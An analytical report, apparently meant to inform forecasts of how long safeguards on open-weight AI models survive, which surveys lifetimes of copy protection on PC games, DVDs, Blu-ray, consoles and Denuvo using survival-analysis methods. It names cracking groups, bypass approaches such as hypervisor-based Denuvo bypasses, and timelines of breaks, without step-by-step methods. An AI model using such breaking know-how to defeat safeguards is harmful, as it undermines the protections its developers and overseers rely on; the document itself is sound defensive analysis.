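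Fading interest can produce a durable fraction even if every safeguard can be broken. Suppose that people lose interest in a model after 60 attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of coming from someone with the resources to break the safeguard, the safeguard has about a 5% chance of surviving them all. If the chance per attempt is 0.5%, its chance of surviving rises to about 74%. Putter and Andersen describe a family of models with this property, in which the cumulative hazard levels off at some value θ and a share exp(−θ) never fails. But a safeguard that survives this way stays intact only as long as nobody takes a fresh interest in it.

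### Two precedents from computer security

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, measured the lifetimes of zero-day exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw with no public fix. Such an exploit loses much of its value once others discover and disclose the flaw. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group of exploit developers. They counted each lifetime from the day the group found the flaw until an outsider made it public.

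The survival analysis covered 127 exploits. Outsiders had disclosed the flaws behind 63 of them, and the other 64 were censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of median survival was 5.07 years (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 7.55). A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.53.

The survival curve did not reach zero by the end of the study, so Ablon and Bogart could not calculate a mean from the data alone. They fitted a constant hazard of 0.145 per year, which gave a mean of 6.9 years. About 1.6 of those years come from the part of the fitted curve beyond ten years, where they had almost no data, so the median is more reliable.

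The constant hazard also underestimated early failures, though by much less than in the invented example. It predicts that 87% of exploits survive the first year, but only 79% did. Of the 127 exploits, 26 failed in the first year, as did 10 of the 96 that entered the second year and 8 of the 79 that entered the third. Ablon and Bogart judged the hazard to be roughly constant because the uncertainty was wide compared with these changes. A constant hazard is reasonable for estimating an average over many years, but a forecast for the first months should use the observed curve.

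How secure the exploits seem depends heavily on the period of observation. Over 14 years, outsiders disclosed about 40% of them. When Ablon and Bogart removed the dead exploits from the collection every year, the median annual loss was 5.76%. Someone could quote the first figure to argue that rediscovery is common, or the second to argue that it is rare.

Cox regression did not identify any characteristic that clearly predicted a long or short life, whether the type of flaw, the platform or access to the source code, but there may have been too few failures to detect such effects. The time developers spent turning a flaw into a working exploit, a median of 22 days, did not seem to matter either. This is a reason not to assume that laborious work leads to a long life, although the 22 days measure only the work done after finding the flaw, not how hard it was to find.

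Ablon and Bogart left out 13 "immortal" flaws, found in products that their makers no longer updated, because the method assumes that every case can fail. The data also came from a single group, and some flaws that seemed secret may have been known to others who kept quiet. Similarly, a model's safeguard can seem intact after someone has privately removed it.

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured time from the release of the software, as a forecast for open-weight models has to do. It recorded when someone first disclosed an exploitable flaw in each of 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and server software. The median time from release to disclosure was 110 days, and the times ranged from one day to more than three years.

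Clark, Frei and colleagues found that the wait for a release's first flaw was usually longer than the wait between its first and second, though one might expect the easiest flaws to come to light at once and later ones to take longer. They call the wait for the first flaw a honeymoon. It was the longer wait in 431 of the 700 releases, or 62%. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, and for major releases it was 1.8. If flaws had turned up independently at a constant rate, the first wait would have been longer only half the time, and the median ratio would have been 1.

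The main explanation Clark, Frei and colleagues give is that attackers need time to become familiar with a program. In support, they found that 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier versions, so those flaws had gone unnoticed for at least one release. When the first flaw was in new code, the honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high as when it was in old code. Some new versions contained flaws already disclosed in a previous one, and including these cases lowered the median wait from 110 to 83 days. They also suggest that a first discovery may attract other attackers or give them useful tools. In that case the hazard would rise because of the discovery itself, not the program's age.

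The two studies suggest different early hazards, high for secret exploits and low for new programs. This may be because they start tracking at different points. Tracking of an exploit starts when somebody has just found the flaw, so other people using similar methods may be close to finding it too, whereas tracking of a program starts when outsiders may never have seen the code. A new open-weight model could resemble either case. If its safeguard works like those of earlier models, attackers already have the familiarity they need, and there may be no honeymoon period of low hazard. An unfamiliar safeguard might have one, but its length would be a better measure of how long attackers take to learn the safeguard than of how strong it is once they have.

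### What a forecast has to assume

A forecast based on past lifetimes needs a defined event, with the same starting point and the same test for every case. For example, Ablon and Bogart had to decide whether a software flaw still counted as alive if the maker had accidentally removed it while rewriting the code. They put such cases in a separate category and left them out of the survival analysis.

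The cases also have to be comparable with each other and with the one being forecast. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues point out that the Kaplan–Meier method assumes the same survival probabilities for early and late entrants to a study. In Ablon and Bogart's data on exploits, outsiders found flaws from after 2008 faster than earlier ones, so the assumption may not hold there. AI models and the tools for altering them change within months, so older safeguard cases may need less weight or a separate curve.

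Censoring must be unrelated to risk, meaning that a protection that leaves the record should be as likely to fail afterwards as those that stay in it. If the publisher in the invented example withdrew its product on day 60 because a crack was about to appear, the withdrawal should count as a failure, and the curve should end at 0.3 instead of 0.375. If the withdrawn protection would have outlasted all the others, the curve should end at 0.4. Calculating both extremes is a simple check, and they could be far apart when there are many withdrawals.

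Finally, unless failures are independent, the forecaster has to model how they depend on each other. Suppose five models each have a 20% chance of losing their safeguards this month. If the failures are independent, all five fail together in about one such month in 3,000. If a single new method would defeat all five or none, all five fail together in one month in five. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, so a forecaster who looks only at averages would miss the difference. Dependence also makes past data less informative than they seem, because ten models defeated by the same method provide evidence about only one discovery.

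## How long protection lasted on early PC games, discs and consoles

Recorded lifetimes of copy protection run from less than zero, when a crack appeared before the product went on sale, to more than twelve years. Much of that range comes from differences between products, such as whether one secret opened everything and whether the maker could replace a broken protection. Some of it comes from what people counted as a break. On a games console, running a home-made program, running a copied game and taking complete control of the machine can happen years apart.

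### PC games on disc

Disc-based protection for PC games had to tell an original disc from a copy. SecuROM, which Sony's disc-manufacturing arm introduced in 1998, eventually did this by measuring where the data lay on the disc. Crack dates for 1990s games are scarce, so the usable record begins in the 2000s.

*Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory* had the longest reported survival from this period. Ubisoft released it with StarForce 3.0, a Moscow company's copy protection, which took much more work to analyse than earlier protections. No public crack of the game appeared until 26 May 2006, 423 days after the North American release on 29 March 2005 and 420 days after the European release. Published counts give 422 or 424 days.

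Other well-known games had no protected period. A crack of *Spore*, which used SecuROM, came out four days before the game's release in 2008. A crack of *Battlefield: Bad Company 2* came out three days before release in 2010, though players reported problems with the crack. A negative lifetime means that somebody obtained the game before it went on sale, so it reflects leaks in distribution as well as the strength of the protection.

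A cracked version of *Assassin's Creed* appeared on 29 February 2008, 28 days before the PC release, but it was an unfinished build that crashed. A crack of the retail version followed more than a month later. The protection's lifetime is therefore minus 28 days if any published copy counts, and above zero if the copy has to work properly.

Each of these games needed its own crack, although experience with one SecuROM or StarForce game presumably helped with the next. (SecuROM's developers later founded Denuvo, whose record is longer and better dated.) Films on DVD did not each need a separate crack.

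### DVD: one secret for every disc

The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypted most commercial DVDs. Every licensed player, whether a standalone machine or a PC program, had to contain a key and the same secret method for unscrambling films. The keys were 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possibilities, few enough for a computer to search. The protection lasted about three years, from late 1996, when DVDs went on sale in Japan, to 1999, when a free program that unscrambled them appeared online.

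The film companies could not change the protection method without making new discs unplayable on millions of existing players, so they kept selling discs whose protection anyone could remove.

All the films lost their protection at the same time, whatever their age. A film released in early 1997 had been protected for more than two years, one released shortly before the program appeared had been protected for a few weeks, and later films had no protection. A list of these lifetimes would range from zero to three years without large gaps, even though a single event would explain them all.

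### AACS: keys that could be replaced

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, was meant to fix both weaknesses. Its keys are 128 bits long, which multiplies the number of possible keys by 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶. It also lets the licensing body revoke keys that have leaked. Each disc carries a block of data that a player with valid keys uses to work out how to unscramble the film. After a leak, new discs carry a new block that doesn't work with the leaked keys. Discs already sold keep the old block, so the leaked keys can still unscramble them.

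In January 2005, before the AACS specification was public, readers of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* voted AACS one of the technologies most likely to fail.

HD DVD players went on sale in spring 2006, and the first public program for copying the discs appeared that December, about nine months later. In February 2007 someone published a key that worked on all discs released up to then. In April the licensing body and the American film industry's trade association began sending letters to websites that had posted the key, which drew more attention to it. The licensing body replaced the key, but the replacement leaked in May, about a week before the first discs that used it went on sale.

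Later rounds are harder to date because anyone who sells a copying program has good reason to keep its keys private. Publishing a key can prompt the licensing body to revoke it.

A small calculation shows what replacement can achieve. Suppose that the licensing body introduces a new key every M days, that each key leaks L days after the first discs using it go on sale, and that L is less than M. If films come out at an even rate, their average protected time is

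L² / (2M)

If keys are replaced every 90 days (M = 90) and each lasts 30 days (L = 30), a third of the films start out protected, for 15 days on average, so the average over all films is 5 days. Replacing keys twice as often raises that average to 10 days. Making each key last twice as long raises it to 20, because more films start out protected and each stays protected for longer. If the key leaks before the discs are on sale, as in May 2007, replacing keys adds no protection, no matter how often it happens.

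### Consoles: hardware and updates

A console maker controls both the machine and its system software, and normally allows only approved programs to run. People who break this restriction can run their own programs, known as homebrew, and usually copied games too. *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010) lists how long the protection on several devices lasted. It lasted one month on Nintendo's Wii, two on Sony's portable PSP, four on Microsoft's first Xbox, six on the Nintendo DS, and twelve on both the GameCube and the Xbox 360.

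Better security generally lasted longer. The exception was the GameCube, whose weak security lasted because, according to Steil, hackers neglected the console until they had finished with the more powerful Xbox, which came out at the same time. Apple's devices, which Steil also listed, suggest that an audience of hackers already familiar with a product can shorten the protection of its successor. The iPhone's protection lasted 11 days in 2007, while that of the iPad, which had similar software and attracted hackers who already knew the iPhone, lasted one day in 2010.

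Control over the chips made a large difference. Intel and Nvidia would not share the designs of the first Xbox's two main chips with Microsoft, so the security system had to sit outside them, where attackers could observe it, according to *Xbox 360*, a technical history of the console's successor. For the Xbox One, released in 2013, Microsoft and the chip maker AMD built a custom processor. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019), one of the Microsoft engineers responsible, said the design treated everything read from the disk, and even from working memory, as untrustworthy.

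Microsoft also protected each layer of the software separately and changed the keys from version to version, so breaking one version did not open later updates and games, as the abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains. In that talk, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first full break, more than 12 years after launch according to Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026). Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update because it lies in the chip itself, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked* reported. But the break applies only to the original model and is very hard to repeat, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. The protection had arguably still not failed, if failure means a copy that ordinary people can use.

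Updates can restore a protection after a break, within limits. According to the transcript of *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress (2010), members of fail0verflow, a group that had worked on the Wii, said that Nintendo had issued nine updates in three years. Only one had a feature that users would want, and the rest were mainly repairs. The group estimated that Nintendo had made about 30 million of the 73 million Wiis sold before it fixed one of the flaws they had found, so the repair came too late for some 41% of the consoles.

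Console makers can pressure owners to install updates by requiring them for new games and online play. An owner who wants to keep a console's protection broken has to stay on the old version and may have to give up the newest games. No developer can apply this pressure with a downloaded AI model.

The PlayStation 5 is now going through this cycle very quickly. On 30 September 2026, TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* described a jailbreak that worked on nearly all versions of the system software and ran copied games, including one released two weeks earlier. Only the newest version, about two weeks old, was safe. Antipov's *PS5 снова взломали* ("PS5 hacked again", 2026) reported that by 20 October hackers had got into the latest version after less than three weeks, though they could not yet extract protected game files. Sony issued another update, and Harper's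 *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (2026) reported that it was partly broken within hours. GamesRadar+'s *New PS5 system update arrives days after hacker teases new jailbreak* covered the latest round, which began on 3 December when Sony released more security fixes, days after a hacker announced that they had broken the previous version.

Nintendo's Switch 2, on sale since June 2025, was first publicly jailbroken in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026). According to Parreno (2026), in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*, the jailbreak lets people run their own code and modify games, but not play copied ones. Parreno's headline is wrong to call the time a record, since most earlier consoles lasted less than 16 months. Nintendo had apparently fixed the vulnerability by 10 November,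 according to Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*.

Harper (2026) noted in *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip* that the hacker had help from an AI coding agent. If such agents greatly reduce the work of finding a flaw, lifetimes from before they existed will overstate how long protections released now will last.

### Did openness to hobbyists protect consoles?

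At the same 2010 talk, fail0verflow argued that consoles attract fewer attacks if their owners can already run their own software, because fewer people then have a motive to break them. The main evidence was the PlayStation 3, which let owners install Linux, a free operating system, when it came out in November 2006. It went more than three years without being broken, while its rivals were broken within a year.

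Steil, a guest speaker rather than a member, supplied the statistics. Of the broken devices on the list, all but the PlayStation 2 were hacked by people who wanted to run Linux or homebrew, and copied games were a side effect. Steil added that this correlation does not establish causation.

The order of events fits the argument. In September 2009 Sony began selling a slimmer PlayStation 3 without the Linux option. The hacker George Hotz then started work on the console, and in January 2010 he gained access to the most protected layer of its software, though this was not a working break. In April Sony released an update that removed Linux from existing consoles if their owners installed it. In August an Australian company announced a device that ran copied games and homebrew, and in December fail0verflow presented a complete break. Sony soon countered the device with an update, but it had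 almost no way to repair the damage from the December break without making older games unplayable, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*.

Steil therefore proposed counting from when Sony closed the system instead of from the console's launch. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) gives a lifetime of 12 months on this basis, the same as for the Xbox 360, whose security was comparable. But that figure depends on which closure and which break one picks. Hotz's partial success came only 4 months after the slim model's release, and the complete break came 15 months after it. The August device also came 4 months after Sony removed Linux from older consoles.

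Another reason for doubt is that the first working break came from a company selling a device, which people wanted largely for playing copied games. Several readers of Steil's article argued that developing such a product takes longer than the four months after Sony removed Linux, so the work had probably begun earlier. They also noted that Steil's list leaves out a 2006 break of the Xbox 360's disc drive, which served only to run copied games. One reply was that the drive break did not let people run their own software, so it belonged in a separate row. That is consistent, but if the list counts only homebrew breaks, homebrew will naturally appear to be the motive.

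The Linux option was also the entry point for Hotz's attack, according to course slides from the University of Arizona. An open feature may therefore reduce the number of people who want to break a machine while making it easier to break for those who still want to.

The Xbox One probably supports fail0verflow's view less than it first seems to. Anyone can register a developer account and run homebrew on it. A commenter on Hacker News recalled a Microsoft developer saying that this was meant to keep hobbyists from joining forces with pirates, though that is second-hand evidence. But the feature appears to have reached ordinary consoles only in 2016. If so, the Xbox One had already survived for more than two years while closed to hobbyists, twice as long as any closed console on Steil's list.

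Sony's PlayStation 4 came out in the same month as the Xbox One, also with an AMD processor, but had no equivalent mode for hobbyists. By early 2018, about four years after launch, people were running copied games on PlayStation 4s with old system software, although Chen said in 2019 that neither console had suffered piracy in almost six years. The Xbox One, which was open to hobbyists, lasted three times as long, as the argument predicts. But it also had unusually strong hardware security, and Tom's Hardware notes that most of its games are available on PC in better quality, which left pirates with less to gain.

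These explanations are hard to separate even in principle. A mode for hobbyists lowers the rate of attempts and better hardware lowers the share that succeed, but the hazard depends only on the product of the two. A console that lasts twelve times as long as usual might have had a twelfth of the usual attempts, a twelfth of the usual success rate, or about 29% of the usual level of both, and the date of the break would be the same in each case. Motive probably matters, as the neglected GameCube also suggests, but two open consoles are too few to tell how much.

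### The lifetimes side by side

In the table, "public dates" means that the lifetime is the gap between widely documented release and crack dates.

| Protection | On sale | Event counted | Lifetime | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory* (StarForce 3.0) | 2005 | Public crack | About 423 days | Public dates |
| *Assassin's Creed* on PC | 2008 | Crack of an unfinished version | −28 days | Public dates |
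| *Spore* (SecuROM) | 2008 | Public crack | −4 days | Public dates |
| *Battlefield: Bad Company 2* on PC | 2010 | Public crack, with faults | −3 days | Public dates |
| DVD encryption (CSS) | 1996 | Free program that unscrambles discs | About 3 years | Public dates |
| AACS, original keys | 2006 | Public program that copies discs | About 9 months | Public dates |
| AACS, first replacement key | 2007 | New key leaks | About −7 days | Public dates |
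| PlayStation 2 | 2000 | Copied games | Unknown | Steil |
| GameCube | 2001 | Homebrew | 12 months | Steil |
| Xbox | 2001 | Linux and homebrew | 4 months | Steil |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | Homebrew | 6 months | Steil |
| PSP | 2004 | Homebrew | 2 months | Steil |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | Linux and homebrew | 12 months | Steil |
| Wii | 2006 | Linux | 1 month | Steil |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Partial access | 38 months | Steil |
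| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Copied games and homebrew | 45 months | Steil |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Complete break | 49 months | GamesIndustry.biz |
| Xbox One, original model | 2013 | Complete break | About 148 months | Pure Xbox |
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | Copied games | At most 70 months | TechSpot |
| PlayStation 5, latest system version in October 2026 | 2026 | Partial access | Under 3 weeks | Antipov |
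| Switch 2 | 2025 | Own code and modified games | About 16 months | Parreno |

The first entry for the PlayStation 5 is left-censored, because earlier breaks had already worked on older system versions.

Nine consoles in the table have a dated break that let people run their own software. Their protection lasted a median of 12 months and a mean of about 27, using 45 months for the PlayStation 3. Leaving out the Xbox One reduces the mean to about 12. Adding the Xbox One's successors as a censored case does not change the median, as they were still unbroken in March 2026 after more than five years. Twelve months is therefore a fair summary of these nine consoles but a poor forecast for the next one, since the times range from one month to twelve years.

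### Missing cases and private breaks

The PC games are the least representative part of the table. People remember *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory* because its protection lasted so long, and *Spore* because its protection caused a public row and a lawsuit. Their average lifetime of about 210 days is not typical of either game, and probably of few others. Hundreds of ordinary games that were cracked within a day, a week or a month got no comparable press coverage, and obscure games that nobody bothered to crack are even less likely to be recorded. Including the missing games could therefore raise or lower the average. Selection bias is less severe for consoles, because there are few of them and almost all are well known, but the PlayStation 2 still has no agreed date.

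The table also includes only breaks that people made public. One reader of Steil's article claimed that a break of the first Xbox had circulated among pirates for some time before someone released it publicly as a way to run Linux. If that is true, the protection lasted less than the four months given in the table.

Hackers sometimes have a reason to delay publishing a break. The hacker who announced the PlayStation 5 break in late November 2026 said it was finished, but planned to withhold it until Sony had patched the flaw, or until 1 January if no patch came. The publication date then depends on the maker's update schedule, and the date the protection failed may never become known.

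## Denuvo crack times from 2014 to 2026 and what changed them

Denuvo is an Austrian company that has sold Denuvo Anti-Tamper, copy protection software for PC games, since 2014. The software ties a game to the buyer's computer and from time to time contacts a Denuvo server to confirm the purchase. Denuvo builds the protection into each game separately, so a crack for one game does not work on the next, although the experience of making it helps with later cracks.

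Denuvo has left a more useful record than any other copy protection. It comes from a single vendor and has protected hundreds of games on the same platform over twelve years, whereas the nine consoles with comparable dates all had different designs. Each game has a public release date, and if a crack spreads, its date is public too. With so many cases, we can see crack times rise and fall from year to year, and often what had changed just before.

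Crackers have defeated Denuvo with cracks, which alter the game, and with bypasses, which do not. The boundary is a little blurred because, as DSOGaming points out, Denuvo still runs in the background even with a crack. Such releases count as cracks here because they change the game itself and the player needs nothing else.

### Crack lists, press reports and their faults

Fans keep public lists of protected games with their release and crack dates, but they follow no common rule for what counts as a crack and do not record failed attempts. Games sites cover fewer games, mostly famous ones and surprises.

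A single reported crack date can be wrong by years. A cracker known as Empress published a crack for *Hogwarts Legacy* about two weeks after the game's release in February 2023. In 2026, DSOGaming reported that the game had taken more than three years to crack, but that was the wait for a later crack by someone else. *Far Cry 5* was cracked in 2018, then made news as a newly cracked game in September 2026.

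Some published averages don't measure how long a game's protection lasted. PlayGround.ru's *Статистика* ("Statistics") put the average crack time of the most active current cracker at 9 to 10 days, but this is probably the average gap between one crack and the next. The headline count is 33 games and the count in the text is 39, all cracked between 14 October 2025 and 4 August 2026. Over those 294 days, that is one crack every 8.9 days for 33 games or every 7.5 days for 39. Many of the games were already years old when they were cracked.

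Sorting games by crack date can also make Denuvo look stronger when crackers are getting faster. On 5 and 6 September 2026, the same cracker released cracks of five games whose median age was about two and a half years. Averaging the ages of those games would suggest that Denuvo was at its strongest, when the cracker had actually become fast enough to work through old games. To avoid this error, a forecaster has to group games by release date and keep the uncracked ones in the data as censored cases.

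Reporters exaggerate as well. In spring 2026 TechSpot wrote that one group was releasing tens of new bypasses every day, but the group had released just over 60 in total when it stopped in September. Outlook Respawn called it unheard of for a Denuvo game's protection to be defeated within weeks of launch, although this had happened within hours in 2017.

### 2014 to 2019: four reversals in five years

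The first games protected by Denuvo went uncracked for about a month, which was already unusual for a PC game. One of them, *Dragon Age: Inquisition*, was cracked in December 2014, within about a month of its release. (The release and crack dates from before 2020 are widely documented.) Denuvo then improved the protection. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, the new version kept games uncracked for about a year and a half, and the main crackers almost gave up.

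*Just Cause 3*, released in December 2015, went uncracked for about 15 months, and *Rise of the Tomb Raider*, released in January 2016, for about six. A year and a half is therefore roughly how long the crackers struggled, not how long a typical game survived.

*Resident Evil 7* came out in January 2017 and was cracked after five days. A forecast based on *Rise of the Tomb Raider* would have been too long by a factor of more than thirty. By autumn, cracks on the day of release were normal, and *South Park: The Fractured But Whole* was one of several big games cracked that quickly in October. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017) argued that one day of protection was commercially useless, because the publisher pays for the licence and extra customer support while the game is protected for almost none of the launch period.

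Around 2018 Denuvo added another layer of protection, and crackers again needed weeks or months for each game. *Assassin's Creed Origins*, released in October 2017 with the extra layer, took about three months to crack. Denuvo had also learned to prepare new versions in advance. TechPowerUp reported that when an Italian group broke what seemed to be the latest version, a newer one was already in use, and the publisher of *Marvel vs. Capcom: Infinite* had quietly updated the game to use it. In the same report, it said that Irdeto, a larger digital security company, had bought Denuvo.

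One person in Bulgaria did much of the work of cracking these versions. Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* (2018) reported that he defeated the newest version in July 2018 after countless hours of work, which he admitted was driven by a personal grudge. Later that month, Bulgarian police seized his computers after a complaint from Denuvo, and he announced that he would stop, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo takes legal action against cracker Voksi*. Other groups carried on, and by 2019 they were again cracking games quickly, including *Metro Exodus* within a week of its February release.

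### 2020 to 2025: two known crackers

For the next six years, according to Tom's Hardware, only two people were actively cracking Denuvo, first Empress and then an anonymous cracker called voices38. Most protected games stayed uncracked. The others were usually cracked long after release, though *Hogwarts Legacy* was cracked within two weeks.

With so few crackers, how long a game stays uncracked depends on its place in a queue as well as on its protection. Suppose publishers release 40 protected games a year and the only active cracker can finish ten. At least 30 games join the backlog each year, even if any one of them could be cracked within a month of someone starting on it. If the cracker's output rises to 60 a year, the backlog shrinks by 20 a year, and games that had seemed safe for years start being cracked. The formula h = a × p, the rate of attempts times the share that succeed,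 does not describe this well because it treats attempts as independent, while a cracker working on one game is not working on another.

The difficulty of the work may also explain why there were only two known crackers. According to Tom's Hardware, it required technical skill, patience or stubbornness, and free time, a combination few people are willing to supply for nothing. A survival curve drawn for these games in late 2025 would have leveled off, with most games apparently safe for good.

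### The reusable bypass

In December 2025 a small collective demonstrated a Denuvo bypass on *Persona 5 Royal* and published an account of it. The bypass relied on a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system. Earlier crackers had to take each game apart separately, but others could adapt the new method from game to game with much less work. The first notable result was a bypass of *Borderlands 4*.

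*Resident Evil Requiem* came out on 27 February 2026 and was bypassed an hour later. A bypass for *Crimson Desert* was circulating on its release day. *Pragmata* was bypassed two days before it went on sale, according to Outlook Respawn. As with earlier negative lifetimes, somebody must have had the game early, but the timing also means that adapting the bypass took hardly any time.

Crackers broke old games along with new ones. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reported the crackers' claim that they had bypassed every non-VR Denuvo game. Even if that claim was somewhat too broad, games from 2020 to 2025 that had stayed protected for up to six years were cracked within months. The plateau of those years seems to have been a lull between waves of failures, like the ones Putter and Andersen simulated, and no one could have predicted from the crack dates up to then when the next wave would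 come.

To use the bypass, people had to switch off some of Windows's security features and let software from anonymous developers run with almost complete control of the computer. TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* warned that this exposed them to malware as well as crashes. Some distributors of pirated games at first refused to carry the bypasses. They began carrying them when a later version required less drastic changes, but continued to label them.

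### Full cracks in 2026

Many players did not want to take that risk, so voices38 still had an audience for ordinary cracks, which took much longer but did not interfere with Windows's security. The full crack of *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared about a month and a half after release, roughly a thousand times as long as the bypass had taken. Tech4Gamers' *Resident Evil Requiem Becomes First Denuvo Title Of 2026 To Be Cracked* reported that it was the first 2026 game with Denuvo to be cracked this way.

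Crack times then shortened. *Doom: The Dark Ages*, released in May 2025, took most of a year and was the first major Denuvo game of 2025 to be cracked, TechSpot reported. *Pragmata* took about a month. *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* was cracked almost immediately after release, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) ("Denuvo is bursting at the seams"), which relays a report by the technology site Notebookcheck. This comparison leaves out games that remain uncracked, so the typical time for a 2026 release must be longer than these examples suggest. But the trend towards shorter times is consistent with the cracker's growing output. Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich* ("Voices38 delivered five Denuvo cracks at one stroke"), inferred from the five September cracks, which followed a pause of 21 days, that the cracker's tools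 had become highly effective.

If so, full cracks were becoming partly reusable too, because most of the effort went into tools that worked on many games. A second cracker returned that weekend with a crack of *Far Cry 5*. Notebookcheck saw this as a new threat, since pirates had relied almost entirely on one person until then.

| Game | Released | Event counted | Time after release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
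| *Dragon Age: Inquisition* | November 2014 | Crack | Up to a month | Public dates |
| *Just Cause 3* | December 2015 | Crack | About 15 months | Public dates |
| *Rise of the Tomb Raider* | January 2016 | Crack | About 6 months | Public dates |
| *Resident Evil 7* | January 2017 | Crack | 5 days | Public dates |
| *South Park: The Fractured But Whole* | October 2017 | Crack | Within a day | Public dates |
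| *Assassin's Creed Origins* | October 2017 | Crack | About 3 months | Public dates |
| *Metro Exodus* | February 2019 | Crack | Within a week | Public dates |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | February 2023 | First crack | About 2 weeks | Public dates |
| *Star Wars Outlaws* | August 2024 | Crack | 2 years | DSOGaming |
| *Resident Evil Requiem* | February 2026 | Bypass | 1 hour | Tom's Hardware |
| *Resident Evil Requiem* | February 2026 | Crack | About 6 weeks | DSOGaming |
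| *Pragmata* | April 2026 | Bypass | −2 days | Outlook Respawn |
| *Pragmata* | April 2026 | Crack | About a month | InternetUA |

The average crack time over this table would not describe any year in it. Crack times changed direction about six times between 2014 and early 2026, or about once every two years. If these changes arrived at a constant rate, the chance of at least one change in the six months before a new game's release would be 1 − exp(−0.5/2), or about 22%. The real intervals were less regular. Several changes came about a year apart, followed by a lull of almost six years, so 22% is only a rough guide to how quickly a forecast based on recent games can go out of date.

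### Did the countermeasures work?

Denuvo can build a new version of its protection into games not yet on sale, and publishers can update existing games to that version, as Capcom did with *Marvel vs. Capcom: Infinite*. An update does little for a game that has already been cracked, because pirates can keep the old copy, but it can protect later additions to the game.

At the end of March 2026 Irdeto announced that it was preparing stronger versions of Denuvo to counter the bypass, and promised that they would not slow games down or require deeper access to players' computers. Irdeto may have had some success, since the bypass of *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection* took a few days instead of hours, which TechSpot attributed to somewhat tougher protection. But *Pragmata* was bypassed before its release in April, and Outlook Respawn judged that Irdeto had so far failed to stop the method.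 Nobody outside the company knows for certain which games had which defences, so a quick bypass may mean either that the countermeasure failed or that the game did not have it.

The crackers played down the improvements. According to Tech4Gamers, voices38 said that the version in *Resident Evil Requiem* had only two new features. One person who releases bypasses argued that Denuvo could never reliably detect software running beneath Windows while Denuvo ran as an ordinary program. Both have an interest in making Irdeto look helpless, but the second argument identifies a real constraint. The bypass gained its advantage by running beneath Windows, and Irdeto had promised its customers that Denuvo would not do the same.

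### The lawsuit over 26 games

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in Northern California. Denuvo does not own the games, so it could not sue for copyright infringement. It sued under the part of US law that forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, which anyone harmed by the breach can invoke. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* lists the 26 games in the complaint, the oldest from 2018 and four from 2026. The complaint's list was already out of date, because it left out the five cracks of early September. Denuvo asked for damages and for an order against cracking any game it protects, including future ones. As far as Van der Sar knows, Denuvo had never sued a cracker in an American court before.

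The lawsuit's first effect was that the group behind most of the bypasses, which Denuvo had not sued, disbanded within two weeks. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* ("DenuvOwO cracks are now evidently history"), reported that the group had released bypasses for more than 60 games. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that a member had cited legal action as a concern. The method outlasted the group, however, and a piracy forum user suggested that others could take it over without much difficulty.

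The defendant has continued to crack games. In October the court let Denuvo demand account details from Discord, Reddit and the games company Valve, but their replies did not reveal the defendant's name, as Van der Sar reported in late November in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. Cracks of *Atomfall* and *Phantom Blade Zero* came out in the meantime. Denuvo has asked for until 15 March to identify the defendant, according to Sobiraj (2026) in *Denuvo versus voices38*.

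It is still unclear whether crack times have lengthened since September. News reports name the newly cracked games but seldom give their ages, and less than three months is too short to tell a slowdown from one of the cracker's usual pauses. A change would show up sooner in bypass times, which could go from hours to weeks if nobody took over the group's work.

Legal pressure should delay cracks more when fewer attackers are left. If n people work independently and succeed at the same rate, the average wait for the first success is proportional to 1/n. Deterring one of two therefore doubles the wait, while deterring one of ten lengthens it by only 11%. Several groups were active at the time of the 2018 arrest, which may be why crack times fell again the next year. If Denuvo had identified either of the two known crackers in the early 2020s, the effect would probably have been much larger.

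### What a crack costs the publisher

In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (*Entertainment Computing*, 2025), William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina estimated how much revenue these delays are worth. The study covers 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, including games cracked in their first week, games cracked months later and games whose protection held.

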